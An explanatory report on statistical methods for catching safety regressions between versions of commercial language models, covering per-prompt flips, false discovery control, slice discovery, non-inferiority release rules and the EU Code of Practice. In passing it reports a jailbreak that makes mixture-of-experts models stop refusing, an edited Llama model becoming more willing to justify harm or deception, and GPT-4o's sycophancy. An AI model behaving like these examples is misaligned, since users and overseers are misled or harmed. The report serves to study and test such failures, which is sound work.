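Companies that build products on a commercial model have to move to a newer version when the developer retires the old one. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) studied what such a move can break. They sent 900 public test prompts to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 times each, changing only the model. The prompts came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), Omni-MATH hard (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions). None of these tests measures safety, but the method would work for safety prompts too.

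Xu and Wu counted a prompt as reliably changed if its share of correct answers differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two model versions and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many prompts.

| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score | Prompts reliably better | Prompts reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
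| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

GPT-5.5 had a higher average than GPT-5.4 on all three tests, but it did reliably worse on 5 to 8 percent of the prompts. To check whether these changes were noise, Xu and Wu randomly reassigned the answers to the two versions and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. At least 95 percent of the repetitions flagged no prompts.

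The shares are probably higher than on an ordinary test, because Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests with many prompts that the models got right only some of the time. A safety test on which both versions nearly always refuse would have fewer flips.

The average SuperGPQA score rose with GPT-5.5, but the score for military science fell from 54.5 to 27.0 percent. This subject had only four questions, too few to show whether GPT-5.5 is worse at military science in general.

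A decline can also have a less serious cause than it seems. On IFBench, Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5, but the gap shrank to 0.04 points when the grader ignored small formatting differences. Those differences still matter to a company whose software needs an exact format. In a safety test, reading the flipped responses could similarly reveal a grading problem, as with GPT-5.5's low hate score, which resulted from permitted translation requests.

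### Why one response per prompt is not enough

Some verdicts flip even when the model has not changed, as the control tests with Qwen3-8B showed. To measure the effect on their comparisons, Xu and Wu picked one of the 50 answers at random for each prompt and model. Across three upgrades (including one directly from GPT-5.4 to Sol) and three tests, this produced 175 negative flips, of which 87 were reliable regressions. The full data contained 202 reliable regressions, so comparing single answers missed more than half of them.

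Using ten answers per question from two small Llama models, Cacioli (2026) found a similar problem in *Beyond the Mean*. A comparison of single answers missed 179 of the 425 reliable changes, or 42 percent. Of the 329 changes it reported, 83 were within the noise.

Predicting which prompts will flip would take less compute than sampling each one repeatedly. Sheng and Lu tried to predict flips in six updates of open-weight models, using signals such as the new model's confidence and how much its word probabilities differed from the old model's. Some signals helped on some tasks, but none was best for every task or every update.

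### Controlling the false discovery rate

If a developer tests 1,000 unchanged prompts separately at the 5 percent level, it can expect up to 50 false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, give the rule. The developer sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank r for which:

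p-value at rank r ≤ r × q / m

Here m is the number of tests and q is the accepted false discovery rate. The developer then flags every result up to that rank. The table shows an invented example with ten domains and a q of 5 percent.

| Rank | p-value | Limit | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.017 | 0.015 | No |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 | Yes |
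| 5 | 0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 6 to 10 | all above 0.05 | 0.030 to 0.050 | No |

The fourth domain is the last one whose p-value is within its limit, so the developer flags the first four, including the third. Testing each domain at 0.05 would flag five. The stricter Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, would flag only two.

With many prompts, the limits become strict. If only one of 1,000 prompts has changed, its p-value must be 0.00005 or lower to be flagged. Even a prompt that went from always safe to always unsafe would need nine responses from each version to get a p-value that low with Fisher's exact test. A rise from 0 to 10 unsafe responses in 50 has a p-value of 0.0012, which is low enough only if at least 24 prompts have p-values that small.

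A search limited to flagged prompts could therefore miss a regression spread thinly over a domain. Suppose the unsafe rate rises from 2 to 10 percent on each of 100 extremism prompts, and the developer collects ten responses to each from both versions. Hardly any prompt would show a statistically significant change on its own. Across all 100 prompts, however, the old version would give about 20 unsafe responses and the new one about 100. It is safer to group all the prompts and compare the average change in each group.

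### Grouping the prompts

The simplest way to group prompts is by labels they already have, such as topic, language or length. Slice finding, or slice discovery, is the automatic search for groups on which a model does badly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that early methods relied on existing labels, so they could find a problem only if there was a label for it.

Newer methods often use embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A clustering program then groups prompts with similar lists, without predefined categories. A person or a language model has to describe each group afterwards.

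Human reviewers can also help define a group without reading every example. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) used a program to choose which examples to label, picking those whose membership in a group was most uncertain. The method achieved competitive accuracy on several groups of errors in toxic comment detection, using 2 to 10 percent of the available labels.

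### Why a suspicious group needs fresh prompts

Suppose a developer checks 100 domains for declines with a test that has a 5 percent false-alarm rate. If nothing has changed, the developer should expect to flag five domains, and the chance of flagging at least one is 99.4 percent.

Now suppose two of the 100 domains have become less safe, and the test has 80 percent power to detect each decline. On average, the test would flag 1.6 of the domains that declined and 4.9 of those that didn't change, so about three-quarters of the flags would be false. Repeating the test on fresh prompts in the flagged domains would leave about 1.3 real regressions and 0.2 false ones. It would also lower the chance of finding each real regression from 80 to 64 percent, so it makes sense to use more prompts in the second test.

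The Benjamini–Hochberg method would also remove many false leads, but it assumes that the developer chose the domains without looking at the results, which isn't true of groups built around the flips. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that correctly classifies 90 percent of pictures of zebras with people. A search program that returns only the misclassified 10 percent would make the model appear to fail on all such pictures.

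Chance alone can produce clusters with suspiciously many flips, even when the prompts are clustered without using the flips. Suppose 40 of 2,000 prompts flip at random, and the 2,000 are divided into 100 clusters of 20. About half the time, at least one cluster would contain three or more flips, a rate of at least 15 percent compared with 2 percent overall.

Repantis and colleagues used 115 questions from LongBench v2, a test of understanding long texts, to look for groups of questions on which Claude Haiku 4.5 made unusually many or few errors. They tried 34 properties, and for 20 of them the error rate differed by at least 10 points in the part of the data used for the search. Only one of these differences was larger than random shuffling would usually produce, and it shrank from 36 points to 5 on the held-out questions.

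Confirmation can also miss real problems if the samples are small, so an unconfirmed group may still have regressed. In simulations with about 55 to 80 questions for the search and as many for the confirmation, Repantis and colleagues confirmed a real 15-point difference less than 10 percent of the time. They needed a difference of at least 36 points to confirm it 80 percent of the time.

To check a suspected safety regression, the developer should describe the suspicious group in words and then write new prompts that fit the description. Rewording the prompts that flipped would only show that the new version fails on those particular requests. Detecting a rise from 2 to 10 percent takes about 160 prompts per version, as in the ten-domain example. The developer should estimate the regression's size from the new prompts alone, because the original ones made the group look suspicious.

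### What automated searches have found

People can easily misread the output of a slice-finding program. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of pictures, many of which an image-recognition model had got wrong. The students described where they thought the model failed, and the researchers checked each description on a new sample of pictures that matched it. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy was at least 20 points lower on that sample.

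| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Domino, a slice-finding program | 73% |
| PlaneSpot, another such program | 49% |
| Randomly chosen errors | 35% |

Even with the better program, more than a quarter of the leads were false. Groups that were easy to describe were no more likely than other groups to be real weaknesses, so a developer can't substitute a convincing description for new data.

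In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) automated the whole search for differences between two versions of a language model. One language model reads both versions' responses to related prompts and describes a possible difference. A second language model then uses that description to judge which version wrote each of a new set of responses. Pope and colleagues keep the descriptions that pass a statistical test with a false discovery rate of 5 percent. The average cost is about $0.09 per description.

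The search found a side effect nobody had been looking for. After researchers changed ten facts inside a Llama 3 model, it began making unrelated remarks about Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union, and became more willing to justify harm or deception. A standard test based on yes-or-no answers showed almost no change.

When the change to a model was narrow, many proposed differences failed confirmation. For a Llama 2 model trained to forget Harry Potter, about 11 of 200 passed. The method recovered every personality that Pope and colleagues had deliberately added to a model, but these personalities affected responses on many subjects, which makes them much easier to find than a regression in one domain. The researchers warn that their search may miss rare failures.

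In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran a similar search, using 1,000 WildChat prompts to find differences and 500 new ones to check them. The search detected harmful advice from a model trained on risky financial advice, although this appeared on only 3.4 percent of the new prompts. It missed another model's hidden assumption that the user was female, because the model never expressed it in its responses to those prompts.

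Kempf and colleagues do not think such methods have been tested well enough to serve as a safety audit on their own. As with deployment simulation, a random sample of conversations may include none on a rare topic, and then no way of grouping the results could reveal a regression on that topic.

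## A release test that requires every domain to pass

A developer that finds no regressions must still decide whether the new model is safe enough to release. In their paper on certifying model upgrades, Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the old model only if the new one passes a non-inferiority test in every listed domain. The test requires data showing that any decline is within the allowed margin.

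### Three release rules

Let D be the true change in a domain's safety score, the share of responses that are safe, so that a negative D is a decline. The test gives an estimate of D, written D̂, with a standard error σ. The margin is ε, and z is 1.645 for a one-sided test at the 5 percent level. Zhang and colleagues compare three rules that a developer might use:

| Rule | The new model passes if |
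|---|---|
| Point estimate | D̂ ≥ −ε |
| No detected harm | D̂ + zσ ≥ −ε |
| Non-inferiority | D̂ − zσ ≥ −ε |

The point-estimate rule ignores sampling error. Under the no-detected-harm rule, a model fails only if the decline exceeds the margin even on an optimistic reading of the data. OpenAI in effect used this rule, with a margin of zero, for its "comparable" verdicts on GPT-5.5 Instant. Under the non-inferiority rule, a model passes only if the decline stays within the margin even on a pessimistic reading.

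In Zhang and colleagues' example, the model's true safety score has fallen by 20 points, the margin is 5 points and the standard error is 10 points. About 30 prompts per version would give this standard error if the unsafe rate rose from 10 to 30 percent. The no-detected-harm rule passes any model with a measured fall of up to 21.4 points, so it releases this one with a probability of 0.558. The non-inferiority rule passes the model only if it scores at least 11.4 points better than the old one, which would happen by chance with a probability of 0.00083.

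The next table repeats the calculation for other standard errors.

| Standard error | Point estimate | No detected harm | Non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.1% | 8.8% | below 0.001% |
| 10 points | 6.7% | 55.8% | 0.08% |
| 20 points | 22.7% | 81.5% | 0.8% |

As the test gets smaller, the probability of releasing this model approaches 95 percent under the no-detected-harm rule. The non-inferiority rule keeps that probability at or below 5 percent for a test of any size.

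The non-inferiority rule also rejects many harmless models. When the standard error is 10 points, an unchanged model would pass only 13 percent of the time. Raising that pass rate to 80 percent would take about 25 times as many prompts.

### Why ten tests need no correction

Evaluators who test many domains often raise the threshold for detecting harm in each one to limit false alarms. Under the no-detected-harm rule, this correction makes harmful releases more likely, because a larger z makes every domain easier to pass.

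The non-inferiority rule needs no such correction. In each domain, the test starts from the assumption that the decline is at least as large as the margin, and computes a p-value for the evidence against that assumption. The developer then looks only at the largest p-value:

release only if max(p₁, p₂, …, p_K) ≤ 0.05

Statisticians call this an intersection–union test. Suppose the new model is unacceptably worse on extremism and fine in the other nine domains. It must pass the extremism test to be released, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. The other nine tests can only lower its chance of release, so that chance is at most 5 percent even if the results in different domains are correlated.

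Zhang and colleagues checked this by simulating each setting 20,000 times, with 512 prompts per domain and a margin of 2 points. The harmful model declined by 2.2 points in one domain and improved by 8 points in all the others. The safe model improved by 1 point in every domain.

| | 1 domain | 8 domains | 32 domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful model released, point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
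| Harmful model released, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Harmful model released, non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Safe model released, non-inferiority | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The 99.7 percent figure is close to the worst case, because a 2.2-point decline is barely beyond the margin and no test of this size could reliably detect it. With the same 32 domains and 512 prompts, a model with a 4-point decline would pass the no-detected-harm rule about 77 percent of the time, and one with a 6-point decline about 5 percent of the time. So the rule does stop large regressions when the test is reasonably big.

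The last row of the table shows that requiring every domain to pass can reject a safe model. Each extra domain adds another chance to fail by bad luck, and with 32 domains the safe model failed three times in four. With 2,048 prompts per domain, it passed almost every time.

A safe model is more likely to pass if sampling error is shared across domains. When Zhang and colleagues made all 32 domains depend on the same random draws, the safe model passed 96 percent of the time with 512 prompts. A developer who writes different prompts for each domain should expect a pass rate closer to the 24 percent, because an unlucky choice of extremism prompts doesn't make an unlucky choice of self-harm prompts much more likely.

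### Testing several candidates on the same prompts

Because a candidate model must pass every domain, the test needs no correction for multiple comparisons across domains. It does need one when a developer tests several candidates, since only one has to pass and each additional candidate raises the chance that an unsafe model passes by luck.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates that were each slightly too unsafe and tested them on the same 2,048 prompts. At least one passed in 97.5 percent of trials. Dividing the 5 percent error rate by the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0 percent. The simulated results were independent of one another, but real candidates tend to be variants of one model, so the 97.5 percent figure would probably be lower in practice.

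A developer can run into this problem without ever planning to test 100 models. If a model fails, the team adjusts it, runs the same test again and repeats this until something passes, then the passing result no longer has a 5 percent error rate. The procedure Zhang and colleagues recommend is meant to prevent this:

1. Keep an exact copy of the old model, and fix the domains, scores, margins and error rate.
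2. Build and compare candidates on development data, then freeze one of them.
3. Run the old model and the frozen candidate on the same new prompts.
4. Release the candidate if it passes in every domain. Otherwise keep the old model and end the attempt.
5. Record the outcome, and use separate data to describe the model's performance.

A repaired model counts as a new attempt and needs new prompts, unless the developer planned for repeated testing from the start.

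Even then, the 5 percent is the chance that a harmful candidate passes, not the chance that a released model is harmful. Suppose a developer tests 50 harmful candidates that each have a 5 percent chance of passing, and 50 harmless ones that each have a 13 percent chance, as in the example with a standard error of 10 points. On average, 2.5 harmful and 6.5 harmless models would pass, so more than a quarter of the released models would be harmful. With the same 5 percent error rate, that share would be smaller if the test had enough power to pass more of the harmless models.

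### Ten runs on handwritten digits, and no release

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on very small but real neural networks that recognise handwritten digits. Each of the ten digits was a domain, and the margin was 3 points. They trained an old model, trained it further to get an updated one, and then searched for the best blend of the two by averaging their weights.

In five runs, continued training used only the digits 0 to 4, and the updated model's accuracy fell from 94.8 to 73.0 percent, while the blends scored about 94.9 percent. In five more runs, training used all ten digits, and accuracy rose to 95.9 percent for the updated model and about 95.5 percent for the blends. None of the ten blends put forward for release passed the test, so the procedure kept the old model every time.

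No model could have passed the test. With only 35 to 37 test images per digit, the method Zhang and colleagues used required a candidate to score about 38 percentage points better than the old model on every digit, and the old model was already right more than 90 percent of the time. The experiment shows that the software falls back on the old model as intended, but not that the procedure can approve a useful update.

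### The price in prompts

Zhang and colleagues give a formula for the number of prompts per domain that is enough to pass a safe model with a chosen probability:

n ≥ W² / (2γ²) × [ √ln(1/α) + √ln(K/β) ]²

K is the number of domains, α is the accepted risk of passing a harmful model, and β is the accepted risk of blocking a safe one. γ is the distance between the model's true change in score and the edge of the margin. It is 5 points for an unchanged model with a 5-point margin, or for a model that has improved by 2 points with a 3-point margin. W is the width of the range of possible differences on one prompt. If a response scores 1 when safe and 0 when unsafe, the difference between two versions ranges from −1 to 1, so W is 2.

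With eight domains, γ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and β = 0.20:

n ≥ 4 / 0.005 × (1.731 + 1.921)² = 800 × 13.3 ≈ 10,700

That makes about 85,000 prompts for all eight domains. OpenAI's extremism test seems to have about 53. The number of prompts needed per domain depends little on the number of domains, since one domain would need 7,200 and 32 would need 12,700 each. The distance γ matters far more, because halving it quadruples the number of prompts.

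The required sample is this large mostly because the formula uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores within the given range and so allows for the noisiest possible data. Two versions of a model usually agree on most prompts, and when they do, the difference between their scores varies much less than the inequality allows for.

The clearest case is when no response gets worse. The decline in a domain can't exceed the share of prompts on which the new version does worse, so the exact calculation behind the rule of three applies. If none of 59 prompts gets worse, a developer can rule out a decline of 5 points or more with 95 percent confidence. Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2,400 prompts to reach the same conclusion from two identical sets of verdicts. For a 3-point margin, the exact method requires 99 prompts and Hoeffding's inequality about 6,700. The digits experiment,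 with about 36 images per digit, had too few images even for the exact method.

When some responses do change, a test based on the observed variance needs roughly this many prompts per domain, where the multipliers z_α and z_β are set by the two accepted risks:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (share of prompts on which the versions differ) / γ²

This version of the formula is for an unchanged model, whose better and worse responses balance out. Splitting a 20 percent total risk of blocking a safe model equally across the eight domains gives each domain a risk of 2.5 percent, so z_β is 1.96.

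| Share of prompts on which the versions differ | Prompts per domain |
|---|---|
| 4% | about 210 |
| 10% | about 520 |
| 20% | about 1,040 |
| 100% | about 5,200 |

The first figure is somewhat too low, because it would involve only eight or nine changed responses, and the approximation is poor for such small counts. Zhang and colleagues also warn that ordinary normal or bootstrap intervals do not guarantee the error rate in a sample of limited size. Even allowing for this, a realistic test needs hundreds of prompts per domain rather than 10,000. If the prompts come in related groups, the developer needs still more of them and an interval designed for grouped data, like those in *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026).

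### SafeStart and a three-point margin

*SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) includes a non-inferiority test of a safety change. The paper studies mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small subnetworks called experts and use only a few of them to process each token (a word or part of a word). Companies can speed up these models by using fewer experts per token, but they usually check only that the models stay accurate.

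Under a jailbreak that tells the model not to refuse, Qwen1.5-MoE answered 46.6 percent of harmful requests with its usual number of experts and 65.0 percent with about two-thirds as many. Using fewer experts lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by no more than 1.8 points in the eight models with accuracy results. SafeStart, the proposed remedy, uses all the usual experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response, then fewer.

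To test the remedy, the researchers collected 889 new harmful requests. Before generating any responses, they set the rule that SafeStart would pass if the upper end of a 90 percent interval for the rise in harmful responses was below 3 points. This is equivalent to a one-sided test at the 5 percent level.

| Model | Rise with fewer experts | Rise with SafeStart | Non-inferior at 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
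| Qwen1.5-MoE | 21.4 points | 0.6 points | Yes |
| OLMoE | 10.3 | 0.8 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5.8 | 2.6 | No |

The result for DeepSeek-V2-Lite depends on the choice of rule. Its 2.6-point rise is within the margin, so the model would have passed under both the point-estimate and no-detected-harm rules. It failed under the non-inferiority rule because the true rise could plausibly be more than 3 points.

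Noise lowers the largest measured rise that can pass the test. When Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran the unchanged models twice on 472 requests, 4 to 8 percent of the verdicts differed between runs. With that much noise and 889 requests, a measured rise must be below about 1.5 to 1.9 points to pass, and the limit is even lower if SafeStart changes more responses than a rerun does. In a test with 448 requests and another method of skipping experts, SafeStart did not meet the criterion on OLMoE, although harmful responses rose by only 1.1 and 1.8 points.

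The researchers set the 3-point margin well before they collected the 889 requests but after the first two models had run, which is less rigorous than setting it before seeing any data. They also pooled all 889 requests for each model, so a pass doesn't show that every kind of harm stayed within the margin. To show that, they would have needed to test each harm category separately, with several hundred requests in each.

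### What the EU Code asks for

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has a rule for developers who say that a new model is as safe as an earlier one. The code is voluntary, and developers of the most advanced models can follow the chapter to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The rule applies separately to each systemic risk. The Code names four that developers must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

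A model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a given risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model's scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
- The developer knows of no difference, for example in capabilities or safety measures, that could be expected to materially increase the risk, and has no other good reason to think the risk has increased.

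Lower scores are better here because the benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how often it responds unsafely. The web version in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* explicitly refers to general capabilities and capabilities specific to the risk. The developer may ignore small capability gains that do not materially raise the risk.

The reference model must either have been on the EU market before the chapter appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. The developer must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable.

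A developer that can make this claim doesn't have to arrange independent outside evaluations of the model for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access to it after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it may also be exempt from publishing summaries of its safety documents. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the clause as broad and as one reason the Code concentrates on frontier models.

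Like Zhang and colleagues' procedure, the Code requires every benchmark score to pass, so a good score on one test can't make up for a bad score on another. But it sets no sample size, confidence level or numerical margin. A developer could read "within a negligible margin of error" as "not significantly higher", which is the no-detected-harm rule, and would then find it easier to qualify with a smaller benchmark. However, the Code's instruction to allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin" fits the non-inferiority rule better. The AI Office could resolve this ambiguity by asking for the upper end of a confidence interval on every benchmark.

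The conditions on the reference model may limit biocreep, the slow decline that can result when each new version only has to match the last. If a developer skipped parts of a model's assessment, that assessment is arguably incomplete, so the model could not serve as the reference for the next one, though the Code doesn't say this outright. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or to complete the steps it skipped.

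Most of the regressions in OpenAI's system cards would fall outside this comparison anyway. A model can get worse at refusing requests for gore or extremist material without gaining any dangerous capability, and its benchmark scores would stay the same. The condition about safety measures might cover some of these cases, but only if the developer knows about the change and considers the harm a systemic risk.

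### Who sets the margin

A margin is a judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable, which statistics can't determine. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), a study of automated decision models, defines it as the largest difference that does not matter in practice. The study recommends fixing the margin before anyone sees the data and choosing a smaller one where mistakes do more harm. It uses a margin of 2 points, partly because its paired comparisons could not detect a smaller difference. That reason is practical but risky for safety tests, because it lets people justify a wide margin by running a small test.

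*Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) gives a practical reason for its margin. It allows compressed coding models to lose 3 points because that is less than the smallest gain from moving up to the next larger model it compares (5.2 points). It also reports that its main verdicts would be the same with any margin from 2.6 to 3.1 points. A safety report could include the same check, so readers who prefer a stricter margin could see whether the model would still pass.

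If a domain starts with an unsafe rate of 2 percent, even a small margin allows a large relative increase. The next table shows the effect of different margins in the earlier ten-domain example. The last column is the number of prompts needed for an unchanged model to pass all ten domains 80 percent of the time, assuming no benefit from pairing.

| Margin | Highest unsafe rate within the margin | Prompts per domain and version |
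|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | about 210 |
| 3 points | 5% | about 600 |
| 1 point | 3% | about 5,400 |

With a 3-point margin, the test would block a model with the fivefold increase on extremism, but it would pass a model whose rate had more than doubled. That may be tolerable for gore but unacceptable for sexual content involving minors, so each domain should have its own margin.

Under the EU Code, developers set their own criteria and safety margins, justify them, and report the details to the AI Office. This makes sense because developers know their tests best, but they also gain the most from a generous margin. They could at least publish their margins before testing, as SafeStart fixed its rule before generating responses. A regulator could also set the margins for the few domains where a failure would do the most harm.

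Small permitted losses can also add up. A model could lose almost 3 points in every domain, a substantial overall decline, and still pass. Zhang and colleagues suggest requiring the average score to pass as well. For a series of releases, they too suggest a fixed reference model or a cumulative margin. The risk of error also accumulates across releases. To keep the total risk at 5 percent over ten releases, a developer could allow 0.5 percent for each, which would raise the requirement in the eight-domain calculation from about 10,700 to 14,300 prompts per domain.

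### Does the rule block good updates?

It can, as the digits experiment shows. Keeping the old model can also be risky. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored after the April 2025 update was itself too sycophantic, and a rule that only compares a model with its predecessor does not protect against the predecessor's faults. When an update fixes a serious problem, further testing leaves users exposed to that problem for longer.

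How much a stricter rule reduces improvement depends on how strict it is. *TAME* (2026) tested this on a system that repeatedly edits its own prompt and keeps an edit if its score improves. When any measured improvement was enough, the system accepted 12 edits per run, and 45 percent of them brought no real gain. In seven of ten runs, the prompt at some point became more than 2 points worse than an earlier version. When an edit had to improve the score by at least one standard error, no run had a drop that large. The system accepted only a third as many edits, yet its final gain was about the same (3.4 points compared with 3.7). Requiring two standard errors was too strict, since the final result was 2 points lower and two of the ten runs accepted no edits.

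These results come from small prompt edits judged on performance, so the best threshold for a safety test may be quite different. But they suggest that many of the updates a moderately strict rule blocks are not improvements.

A developer can also plan for a second attempt. In the ten-domain example with a 3-point margin, the developer could run up to two tests on separate sets of prompts and allow each an error rate of 2.5 percent, which keeps the total at 5 percent. Each test would need about 700 prompts per domain instead of 600. A harmless update would pass the first test 80 percent of the time, so only one in five would need the second set of prompts, and 96 percent would pass one of the two tests.

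Another option is to release part of an update. Zhang and colleagues constructed an example with eight domains in which the full update raised the average score by 11.5 points but lowered one domain by 6, far beyond the 1-point margin. With 2,048 prompts per domain, a uniform blend of the old and new models kept 11 percent of the average gain, and a blend that treated two parts of the network differently kept 42 percent. Neither method released a harmful model in any of its 4,000 trials. They designed the example to favour the second kind of blend, which had no advantage in the digits experiment, so the gains in a real language model could be much smaller.

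The developer could also apply the strict rule only to domains where a regression would be hardest to undo, and use the no-detected-harm rule with a reasonably large sample for the rest. That would make testing less expensive and block fewer good updates. The safety report should give the test's minimum detectable change for the remaining domains.
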